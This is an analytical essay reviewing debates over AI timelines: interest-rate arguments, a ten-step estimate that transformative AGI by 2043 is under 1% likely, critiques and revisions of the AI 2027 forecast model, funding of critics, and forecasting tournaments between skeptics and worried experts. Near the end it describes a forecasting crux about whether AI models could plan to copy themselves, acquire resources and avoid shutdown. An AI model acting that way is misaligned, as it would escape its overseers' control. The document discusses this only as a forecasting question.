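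In *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, Jakob (2023) argued that well-informed investors could not profit from the bet. Jakob's example is a machine that pays out $100 on the day after transformative AI arrives. By then its owner is either dead or too rich to care, so the machine is worthless on the last day. Nobody will pay for it the day before, or the day before that, and so on back to the present. Investors who expect AGI would instead spend a little more on themselves. For interest rates to move, something like tens of millions of ordinary people would have to save less, so Jakob compared the rates to a poll of the upper middle class in the US and Europe.

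The argument assumes that nobody else will see AGI coming in time. Joel Becker replied that an investor who expects AGI should also expect others to see it coming, and could publicize the prediction after placing the bet. Rates would then rise while money was still worth having. Carl Shulman, a researcher who knew many investors with short timelines, said that they were betting on AGI, but through AI shares, where the returns were better. Some of them thought that property might still matter after AGI. Shulman also saw no need to infer the beliefs of investors in general from bond prices, since it was clear from reading their statements or talking to them that most did not expect explosive growth.

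Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had rejected share prices as a guide in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*. They argued that AI that kills everyone would not make AI companies more valuable, and that even safe AI might lower share prices by raising interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today.

### Whether people would really save less

Matthew Barnett's objection would apply even if markets were perfectly efficient. He suggested that investors who came to expect transformative AI might save more, because they hoped to live much longer or feared missing out on fortunes that others were about to make. The extra saving would push interest rates down, so low rates would be compatible with short timelines. Another user, Linch, pointed out that most of the other rebuttals accepted the choice between efficient markets and short timelines, whereas Barnett's suggested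 that both might be true.

Barnett was also fairer to the essay than most of its critics. He agreed with Eth that markets did not expect transformative AI, but thought it was worth testing an obvious-seeming theory against precise predictions.

The economist Tyler Cowen had introduced the essay to a wider audience in Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023). He later explained his own doubts in Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023). In the textbook account, AI raises rates by making investment more profitable. But Cowen thinks investors capture little of the gain from fundamental inventions (Gutenberg did not become a billionaire), and that real returns have been falling for centuries despite some very productive periods.

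New inventions could also keep people saving. If AI creates valuable new things to buy, an extra dollar might still be worth a lot to someone who is already rich. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* reports that Chow and colleagues have since added this caveat. The commenter thinks it weakens their argument without refuting it, because past inventions have only partly offset the tendency for each extra dollar to matter less as people get richer.

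These objections make it risky to infer the probability of AGI from interest rates. They do not show that investors in 2022 secretly expected AGI, and hardly any of the critics thought they did. Ted Sanders, who co-wrote the losing essay, objected when a reader called the interest-rate argument all but refuted. He thought it was some evidence against AGI coming soon that people with a lot of money at stake were acting as if it wasn't, even if they might well be wrong. He also admitted that markets had recently misjudged Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI.

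### The argument since 2023

Chow and colleagues turned the essay into an academic paper. By December 2024, they had used data on growth expectations and real rates from many countries and concluded that expecting higher long-term growth causes higher long-term real rates. The original essay had shown only a correlation between the two, in four countries over a few decades. But the new evidence comes from periods of ordinary growth, and people might respond differently to the prospect of 30% annual growth. Halperin discussed the same argument, and the gap between AI's strong benchmark results and its limited economic effects, in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (2025).

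By the start of 2026 the US 30-year real rate had risen to roughly 2.5%, about a percentage point above its level at the end of 2022. In the essay's model, a rise of that size would be consistent with a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. But inflation, government borrowing and central bank policy also affect rates, and Chow and colleagues had declined to attribute a two-point rise during 2022 to AI. A skeptic who cited low rates as evidence in 2022 should count the later rise as weak evidence the other way.

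Experts still disagree about the direction of the effect. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US Federal Reserve, has said that AI will make almost everything cheaper. The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher* suggests that this belief is why he voted to leave rates unchanged while inflation was far above target. But falling prices would not support the critics' argument. As Halperin told one of them, a 5% interest rate with prices falling by 25% is still a real rate of 30%.

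### Ten steps to transformative AGI

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied the contest's strict definition literally and asked what would have to happen for AI to do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. Sanders worked at OpenAI, and Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK. Both thought that AGI was likely in the long run and might threaten humanity, and they gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100.

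Each probability in their list assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The last column shows the product so far.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
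| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The cost step lowers the overall probability the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that matching a human brain takes 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, and that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected computers to become at most 100 times more cost-efficient within 15 years. AGI would therefore be cheap enough only if it needed roughly a thousandth of the brain's computation, which they thought possible but unlikely.

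None of the ten probabilities looks extreme, and their geometric mean is 58%, but multiplying them gives a small number. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give 11%, and ten with a 90% chance each give 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they thought theirs was fair because they had described each step broadly enough to allow for many routes and had accounted for how success in one step would affect the next.

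### Objections to multiplying the steps

Several readers objected that the steps are not independent. If companies invent AGI, for example, they will have far more reason to build chip factories. This is true, but the paper's calculation allows for it. The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, whether or not they are linked. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used these conditional probabilities, and said they would have put the chance of a massive growth in chip production well below 46% if AGI were not on the way.

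A better objection is that people find such conditional estimates hard and set them too low. To estimate the seventh or eighth step, forecasters have to imagine a world with cheap AGI, clever robots and new factories everywhere, and they tend to picture the present one instead. Small errors compound. If the right figure for every step is 90% and a cautious forecaster says 80%, the final estimate falls from 35% to 11%. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy" and says that a forecaster who uses enough stages can make almost any event look improbable, including ones that later happen.

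Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave an example from the paper. Its figure for war depends heavily on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but he argued that Taiwan would probably matter less if chip production had already grown massively. Sanders called this a great criticism and agreed that the estimate might be too tied to the present. Even removing the risk of war altogether, however, would only raise the paper's overall result from 0.40% to 0.57%.

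Ngo's other criticism matters much more. The paper has five ways for events to push AGI off track and none for events to push it back on. He suggested three:

- an international race
- a scientific breakthrough made by an expensive early AGI
- an economic boom that floods AI with money

If each had a 5% chance of getting transformative AGI back on schedule, the total would be about 14%, more than 30 times the paper's figure. Even at 1% each, it would be about 3%. Ngo conceded that a world decades behind schedule would find it hard to catch up, which would justify very low numbers. Sanders replied that he and his co-author had not given these scenarios any explicit probability, and that it was "very reasonable" to do so. This weakened the headline figure, because "under 1%" holds only if such recoveries are extremely unlikely.

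Paul Christiano doubted that the probabilities of the steps should be multiplied at all. If five independent scores are each as likely to be above average as below, the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their total is above average is 1 in 2. Christiano thought AGI depended on something like the total, because better algorithms can make up for expensive chips and cleverer AI can work with cruder robots. Sanders answered that the probabilities were conditional, and Christiano replied that this did not help. Christiano was right about the principle but at first overlooked how far the paper followed it. Its cost step already weighs software needs against hardware progress, and he corrected his comment once he noticed this.

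Christiano also tested the paper's estimate of the brain's computing power against self-driving cars. If driving uses a tenth of the brain, the estimate implies that a computer would need at least 10¹⁹ calculations a second to drive. Self-driving cars on the road in 2023 used about 10¹⁴. Sanders thought this was an excellent argument and said that perhaps he and Allyn-Feuer should change their estimate. But he resisted because the cars still coped badly with new cities and unusual situations. He had already granted that the estimate might be 10 or 100 times too high. That would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of the cost step and bring the total to between 0.65% and 0.9%, still under 1%.

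Others objected to the essay's definition of AGI, since an AGI could threaten humanity without being cheap or having a robot body. One reader removed the steps on cost and robots and got 4%. Removing the step on chips and power as well raised the estimate to 9%. Sanders replied that the essay used the contest's main definition and would have given a higher figure for a looser one. The essay therefore answered the question the contest had set, which was narrower than the one its readers cared about.

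### What can be checked in 2026

The cost of running models is the easiest input to compare with current data. A commenter noted in 2023 that GPT-4 already wrote text for much less than $25 an hour, and today's models often do far harder work for less than that. These low costs are a reason to raise the 16%, but they do not show that the step has succeeded, because the step is about an AI that can do nearly any job, including jobs that no current model can do at any price.

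Raising it to 100% would bring the total to 2.5%. If the steps on algorithms and learning were also certain, the total would still be only about 10%, because robots, factories and the five possible derailments would remain. So someone who thinks AI progress since 2023 has made the paper's answer absurd also has to dispute the later steps, or the practice of multiplying the probabilities together.

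Robots that can do most manual work are still neither cheap nor common. Sanders pointed out in 2023 that plenty of intelligent people would operate a robot remotely for $1 an hour, yet hardly any employers hire them to do so, which suggests that the robots' bodies are an obstacle as well as their software. The step on chips is harder to check because the world might have to produce anywhere from 100,000 to a billion silicon wafers, depending on how much computation AGI needs. Building more factories therefore wouldn't by itself show that there will be enough chips.

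No war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI since the essay appeared. If the risk of all five derailments were spread evenly over the period to 2043, avoiding them for the first three and a half years would raise the chance of avoiding them for the whole period from 38% to about 45%. The overall probability would still be just under 0.5%.

Sanders also named evidence that would change his mind. If by 2030 self-driving cars could quickly learn the roads and rules of a new country, he would have a strong reason to expect AGI sooner. He expected roughly that robotaxis would be all over the US, with few elsewhere and few privately owned self-driving cars. If robotaxis still struggled with crowded car parks, he would expect AGI later. Believers in short timelines seldom offer tests this specific. Neither author appears to have published a revised figure for 2043, though Sanders guessed in 2023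 that the chance of AGI by 2053 might be 3%.

### Arguments met and arguments waved away

Ngo and Christiano both named particular steps in the argument and explained what was wrong with them, and Ngo also calculated what would follow. Christiano was sometimes careless, and Sanders protested that he kept ascribing "silly, impossible beliefs" to the authors, such as that a war over Taiwan would make AGI impossible. But Christiano also volunteered that he had lost a bet on self-driving cars. In 2017 he had expected that the public would be able to hail one in 10 to 20 US cities by mid-2023, and the actual number was one at most.

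Other critics engaged much less with the paper. One began by saying they had not read it and would state their beliefs without justifying them. Several mentioned the multiple-stage fallacy without showing that the paper committed it, although the authors had discussed the problem in their summary. One commenter said the paper's method works fairly well when businesses use it to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and asked for more examples before anyone called it a fallacy. When Bouchard cited the paper in April 2025, another user dismissed it as an example of the fallacy and said it looked like motivated reasoning. A third user objected that nobody could know whether the authors had confused two kinds of probability or just disagreed about AI.

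Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had provided a calculator and repeatedly asked critics to enter their own ten numbers. Christiano declined because he could not tell what some of the steps meant. For instance, how good a robot has to be depends on how clever the AI controlling it is. Sanders eventually suggested that they disagreed mainly about how much AI would speed up its own development, and Christiano agreed. None of the ten steps covers that directly, so two people could enter all ten numbers without discovering why they disagreed.

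## How funders and research organisations respond to criticism

The contest prizes were a small part of what Open Philanthropy spent on work that could contradict its views. Schukraft reports that in December 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), worth $6.3 million over three years. That is 28 times the prize money for the six winning essays. Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded FRI's 2022 tournament, which ended two months before the grants, so it did not commission the results it later called the best recent challenge to its views.

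### Which critics the money reaches

Critics who depend on a funder's grants have a reason to soften their criticism, but FRI's public statements show little sign of this. In 2026 its chief executive wrote that surprisingly few experts in AI companies and policy expected changes as large as those the AI safety community discusses, which is awkward for Open Philanthropy. The chief executive also made a point that is awkward for skeptics, writing that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress.

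A more plausible complaint is that Open Philanthropy pays for criticism mainly when it comes in a form the funder already uses. FRI asks people how likely specific events are by specific dates. Epoch AI, another large grantee, was co-founded by a capability skeptic, Besiroglu, but it measures trends in AI. Both organisations suit skeptics who make forecasts from data. They do less for someone like the neuroscientist with an undeveloped objection, because a forecasting study would record the doubt only as a number. Two grantees are too few to show how many such people apply for money or get it.

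FRI's tournament found that forecasters expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and that disagreements about AI's impact did not depend on progress on those benchmarks. According to FRI's chief executive, this partly inspired Open Philanthropy to ask for proposals for better benchmarks. The challenge to Open Philanthropy's views therefore shifted some funding towards measuring AI, but not away from AI risk. This could still help skeptics if the better benchmarks expose weaknesses that the old ones missed.

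Outsiders, including the economists who reviewed Davidson's report, also examined the funder's timeline reports. In 2022 a volunteer team checked a blog post in which Karnofsky summarised the evidence. Karnofsky gave transformative AI a two-in-three chance by 2100, although two of the reports he drew on gave estimates of about 20% and about 80%. The team thought his forecast was reasonable but wanted to know how much weight he had given each source. It also pointed out that six of the nine detailed pieces he listed were Open Philanthropy's own analyses. After an earlier version of the review, Karnofsky added a note on why one report had not had outside reviewers.

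### The 2026 dispute over paying forecasters

In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), Marcus Abramovitch argued that effective altruists had put nearly $100 million into forecasting with no tangible results. He had spent about a year as the top-ranked user of the prediction site Manifold, so he risked some status by making this argument. He compared forecasting to cryptocurrency, saying that supporters of both look for problems their tool might solve. He argued that funders who back projects that are unlikely to succeed must also stop funding the ones that fail, and he suspected that forecasting had survived because it was part of the community's culture.

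FRI's chief executive shared many of these concerns but thought Abramovitch was wrong to compare forecasting with charities that can point to hens out of cages or lives saved from malaria. On this view, FRI is more like a think tank, whose benefits are spread widely and hard to measure. Governments and donors spend billions of dollars on AI policy, so it seems reasonable to spend a small fraction of that on finding out whose forecasts to trust. The chief executive said FRI had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but could not share many of the details.

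This defence has the same weakness as secret reasons for short timelines, because FRI shows its confidential evidence to its funders and outsiders have to rely on the funder's judgement of its own grantee. But Abramovitch's figures also call for caution. He wrote that FRI had received tens of millions of dollars and that another group, the Swift Centre, had received millions. Someone from the Swift Centre replied that it had not received millions. Abramovitch, who had added up figures from the funder's spreadsheets, promised to correct the post.

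The complaint dates back at least to Open Philanthropy's announcement of its forecasting programme, when a commenter on *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* called the platforms it funded "underwhelming on publicly observable impact per dollar". Coefficient Giving had closed its separate forecasting fund by the 2026 dispute, though Abramovitch expected it to keep making forecasting grants. Skeptics have a stake in this funding because without it there might be far fewer studies that put long timelines on record.

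### How the AI 2027 timeline model worked

The best-documented case of a research organisation revising its work in response to criticism is *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplied a model intended to show that the date was plausible.

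The model forecasts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder". Using 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The simpler of two methods extends METR's time horizons:

1. Start with a horizon of 15 minutes, the length of task that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 80% of the time.
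2. Choose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland's median was 10 years and Nikola Jurkovic's was six weeks.
3. Work out how long the horizon would take to grow that much if the first doubling took 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that every doubling would take equally long, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take longer.
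4. Add about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough.
5. Shorten the wait because AI will speed up AI research along the way.

A program repeated the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs, and the median answer was 2027 for both Lifland and Jurkovic. The second method estimated when AI would master RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering, and added time for further obstacles such as very large codebases. It gave Lifland a median of 2028 and Jurkovic 2027. Once they considered factors outside the models, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Three outside forecasters arrived at 2033, so no forecaster's overall median was 2027.

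### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. His main target was the curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

months. With T at 4.5 and α at 0.1, the total can never exceed 45 months, however many doublings there are. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years. When titotal asked the formula for the horizon in 2030, it gave a number involving the square root of −1.

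The starting point hardly matters on such a curve. The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach Lifland's 10 years. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours and leaves out the later adjustments.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

An AI that could only handle tasks 60 billion times shorter would reach the target just eight months later. A Reddit user tried starting from 15 nanoseconds in the full model, which also includes the slower curves. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still 2026.

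Lifland and Jurkovic gave several reasons for expecting faster-than-exponential growth, and titotal thought them weak. One was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. But if companies had held older models longer before release, true progress was slower than the release dates suggested, so this was a reason to expect slower growth. Lifland agreed to remove this argument.

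### The past data and the published graph

titotal checked the model against history by running it backwards. The model multiplied the speed of AI research by about 1.1 in 2025, rising to 8.5 when superhuman coders arrived. In 2022 the multiplier was about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools made research slower than it would have been without them. With the multiplier included, the faster curve also fitted METR's past measurements badly.

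Even a good fit would have proved little. titotal drew two curves with the same number of adjustable parameters that matched METR's 11 data points almost equally well, but by 2030 the time horizon was infinite on one and a few months on the other. With other curves, and some excuses for ignoring inconvenient data, he could forecast superhuman coders within a year, in ten years or never.

The graph on the *AI 2027* website was a separate problem, because its curve did not come from the model. The caption said each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%, and the graph left out the two oldest AI systems in METR's data. Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had nevertheless shared versions of the graph with new results that seemed to support their prediction. Readers could not judge the model by how well that curve fitted the data.

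### What the authors conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo quickly thanked titotal and offered him $500 under a scheme that paid people for finding mistakes. They first wrote that his points would not significantly move their overall median forecast, then crossed this out and said it was plausible that his points would. A full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, followed in late 2025.

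The strange result for 2022 came from a bug. At the halfway point to superhuman coders, the program calculated AI's speedup of research as the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant it to average only the speedup above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The published model therefore greatly overstated how much AI would help with research before superhuman coders arrived. Correcting the bug made the median date for superhuman coders nine months later.

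With the bug fixed, the faster curve fitted past data much better and the exponential one fitted it worse. The researchers admitted that this was partly luck, since they had never tested the fit before publishing.

They also apologised for the graph, in which they had found another bug, and added curves generated by their model. They pointed out that the old graph had shown longer horizons for 2025 than a typical run of the model. Comparing the new results with the model itself would therefore have made a stronger case for short timelines. This fairly answers any suspicion that they had drawn the graph to make the forecast look better, but it also means that the public could not properly check the forecast for months.

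Another change was a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". In the discussion of titotal's post, Lifland had hesitated to add one because people outside the rationalist community might conclude that the model was useless. He wondered whether his hesitation was motivated reasoning, and he was right to, because general readers needed the warning more than specialists did.

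### What they still defended

The authors kept the idea of faster-than-exponential growth and decided they should have given it more than a 45% chance. They argue that because METR measures tasks by how long people take to do them, an AI that can beat people at coding tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, since there is no length at which it starts to fail. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if companies can build such an AI with finite computing power and better methods, growth must at some point become faster than steady doubling.

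This is better than the arguments titotal had criticised, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins. Lifland guessed that it would become substantial once AI could handle tasks lasting weeks or months, because longer projects depend more on planning and noticing mistakes. He concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons. The April model had started accelerating at a 15-minute horizon in nearly half its runs.

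The forecasters replied to the nanosecond test that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the first doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI improves, an AI with a much shorter horizon should take longer to complete its first doubling. This addresses the oddest result, but it also confirms that the forecast depends heavily on two numbers, the current doubling time and the 10% reduction. The April model fixed the reduction at 10%. Lifland added uncertainty about it in a May update, and the later model used a median of 8%. In the April model, changing 10% to 8% would by itself have increased the time until the horizon becomes infinite from 45 months to 56.

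Besides the technical dispute, titotal and Lifland disagreed about whether anyone should act on such models. titotal thought people should wait for strong evidence or a well-supported theory before basing life decisions on a model, and should make plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that some decisions cannot wait. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about the next few decades, and ignoring AGI amounts to assuming it is far away. He is right, but a student can allow for a 10% chance of AGI without a model that predicts when it will arrive.

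### How much of the delay came from critics

In the simpler method, addressing every problem raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, together with some smaller improvements of the forecasters' own, moved Lifland's median forecast for superhuman coders from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Fixing the bug titotal found accounted for nine months of the change in the median.

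At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the April version did. Nine months is 15% to 25% of that delay, and the full 27 months is 45% to 75%. These shares are rough because the project rebuilt the model and can't neatly divide the new result among the old corrections. The new model accounts better for diminishing returns to research. By the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it could also use data on how much AI speeds up coding, which makes the disputed curve less important.

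Lifland and Kokotajlo changed their own forecasts by different amounts. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland says he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. He attributes this to corrections to the model and to "downlift", apparently METR's finding that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. He then moved it to 2035 after early results from the new model. Kokotajlo moved his from 2028 to the end of 2030, but he attributed this to a conversation with another researcher and to progress that was somewhat slower than in the scenario. titotal's critique therefore helped to change Lifland's forecast but may have had little effect on Kokotajlo's.

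Revising a forecast in public also drew unwelcome coverage. Several newspapers reported that the forecasters had postponed their prediction of doom, and some exaggerated the change by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. Forecasters who expect such coverage have a reason not to correct their mistakes.

The authors called errors of this size normal in such a new field. Their example was Davidson's model of how AI might speed up its own development, in which correcting some key inputs moves the median forecast for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. If that is right, careless assumptions can also produce timelines that are too long. But that doesn't excuse presenting a fragile forecast to a million people without a clear warning.

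### Critics with and without standing

titotal was well placed to get an answer. He was a familiar writer on the EA Forum, where titotal's post scored 286, more than Ord's essay on reinforcement learning. He had spent weeks questioning the authors, and Lifland checked the article for errors before it came out. Even *The practical value of flawed models*, a post written to disagree with him, called the critique "phenomenal" and its author a fan of his work.

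His tone still drew complaints. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked titotal for the substance but objected to the word "bad" in the title. A commenter who had helped with *AI 2027* agreed that the word was crude. Taylor had predicted that critics of AI would meet this kind of objection, but here it came with detailed replies to the argument. Titotal also withdrew an accusation that the forecasters had left an important input out of their write-up, after they showed him where it was.

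Peter Johnson's case is a better test of whether a critic's standing matters, because he was so new to LessWrong that the site limited how often he could comment. In April 2025 he reported that the model's output barely depended on what AI could currently do. He also said it counted the same evidence twice. Lifland and his co-authors cited the recent speedup in METR's data as a reason for the faster curve, but they separately assumed that AI was already accelerating research, which could explain the speedup by itself. Lifland at first defended the model, then edited his reply to agree that some of its behaviour was unreasonable. The two talked on a call, and Johnson later received $500 too. His suggestions probably moved the median further than the bug titotal found.

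Oscar Davies, another little-known critic, attracted much less interest. His post, *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, scored 18 on the EA Forum and got four comments. It argued that AI 2027 repeatedly cited reports that did not support its predictions. One commenter agreed that citing papers which don't back up a claim is poor practice, but thought titotal's criticisms were "much more concerning".

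Much of that difference may come from the objections themselves. Because the authors had published their code, Johnson and titotal could change a number and show the result, and they didn't need a reputation to do it. Checking Davies's complaint meant reading the cited reports one by one. A skeptic who thinks language models lack something essential has an even harder task, because no parameter in the authors' model represents that possibility.

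## Debates and tournaments between skeptics and the worried

Skeptics whose objections don't fit into anyone's model can still debate the people who disagree with them. FRI has twice recruited skeptics and worried experts to argue with each other, first in a four-month tournament and then in an eight-week debate. Few people changed their minds either time. But they mainly argued about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and most of the skeptics in the eight-week debate expected very capable AI this century.

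### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, explains that people who make policy on these risks already rely on forecasts but rarely state them. FRI wanted the tournament to make numerical forecasts public.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The tournament's full report counts 80 experts, of whom 32 worked on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, and the rest on biological, nuclear or climate risks. The other 89 participants must therefore be the superforecasters, although *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, FRI's own page, reverses the two numbers.

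Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, FRI mixed the two groups so that they could argue with each other. In the fourth, participants read another team's arguments and revised their forecasts one last time.

Most forecasting tournaments pay for accuracy, but nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to pay for it. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) therefore also rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Even some years later, FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* could report outcomes for only 38 of the 172 questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had also suggested scoring people on how well they predict each other's judgements, which gives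 both sides a reason to understand their opponents. But this method can't reward a lone skeptic who turns out to be right about the distant future when everybody else is wrong.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. After four months, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

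### Why so few people moved

Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, where events could soon prove them wrong. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

People who mostly talk to others who agree with them might well make that last mistake. Peter McCluskey, one of the participants, wrote that after so much time on LessWrong he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent AI advances were hype. "I was unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped," he added. His account is small but direct evidence that someone who believes in AI's capabilities can listen to skeptics and still not be ready to answer them.

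Other participants blamed the format. The two groups had been forecasting for months by the time they met, and FRI no longer required them to post on the forum as it had in the first team stage. One participant wanted video calls because comment threads seemed too clumsy for such complicated subjects. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. About 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out, which would leave roughly 72 and 39.

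The dropouts also make the experts' numbers harder to interpret. If the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, as one reader suggested, their estimates of extinction risk might be higher than those of experts in general. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. So the tournament partly compared people close to the alignment field with outsiders, rather than people who know about AI with people who don't.

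### Eight weeks with eleven people on each side

Some readers, including Scott Alexander, thought the superforecasters had not had enough time to absorb the arguments about AI. In April and May 2023, FRI tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project in full. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version, published in *Risk Analysis*.

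The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all given AI-caused extinction a chance below 1% in the tournament. FRI expected the 11 people in the worried group to give a chance above 10% to an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended the first candidates for the worried group before FRI searched more widely. Asking them was reasonable, since critics had complained that the tournament lacked people who could argue the case well. Still, a funder with a stake in the argument helped choose the representatives of the side closer to its own view. FRI chose the skeptics itself, from tournament participants who had explained their forecasts well and seemed easy to work with.

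The preparation also gave the case for concern a more thorough hearing than the case for doubt. The skeptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues mention no equivalent reading list for the worried group. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant, though the worried participants may have needed less preparation because many of them studied AI risk for a living.

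Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side in which each had to summarise the other's views. By the end, both groups could state their opponents' best arguments about as well as the opponents could. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the worried group's understanding of their views, and six of the 11 worried participants were satisfied with the skeptics' understanding of theirs. Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to be the main reason they still disagreed.

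The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even the larger change owed little to the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument from the project, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Some skeptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, and their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

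A change from 0.10% to 0.12% means little. When FRI surveyed the public for the tournament, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered people's estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. Trained forecasters are probably less sensitive to the wording, but FRI had not tested this.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't change many minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. The lack of change in beliefs about AI is therefore only weak evidence that either side was unusually closed-minded.

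### How a crux earned its score

FRI also asked the participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger disagreement. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, most about events before 2030. FRI turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if that event happened.

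A good crux has to have a reasonable chance of happening and make a large difference if it does. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two in one score:

value = P(C) × D(if C happens) + (1 − P(C)) × D(if it does not)

P(C) is the chance of the event, and D measures how far the answer would move someone's estimate of catastrophe from its present value p to a new value q:

D = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

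For example, suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks an event has a 35% chance of happening, and she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if it happened and lower it to 15.7% if it did not. With logarithms to base 10, the event scores 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.217, so the event is worth about 2% of that, which made it a good crux by this project's standards.

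A second score measured whether the answer to a question would bring two people closer to agreement. The best question by this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The table shows how the answer would affect a typical pair, to whom the researchers gave the aliases Blake and Yael.

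| | Blake, a skeptic | Yael, worried | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
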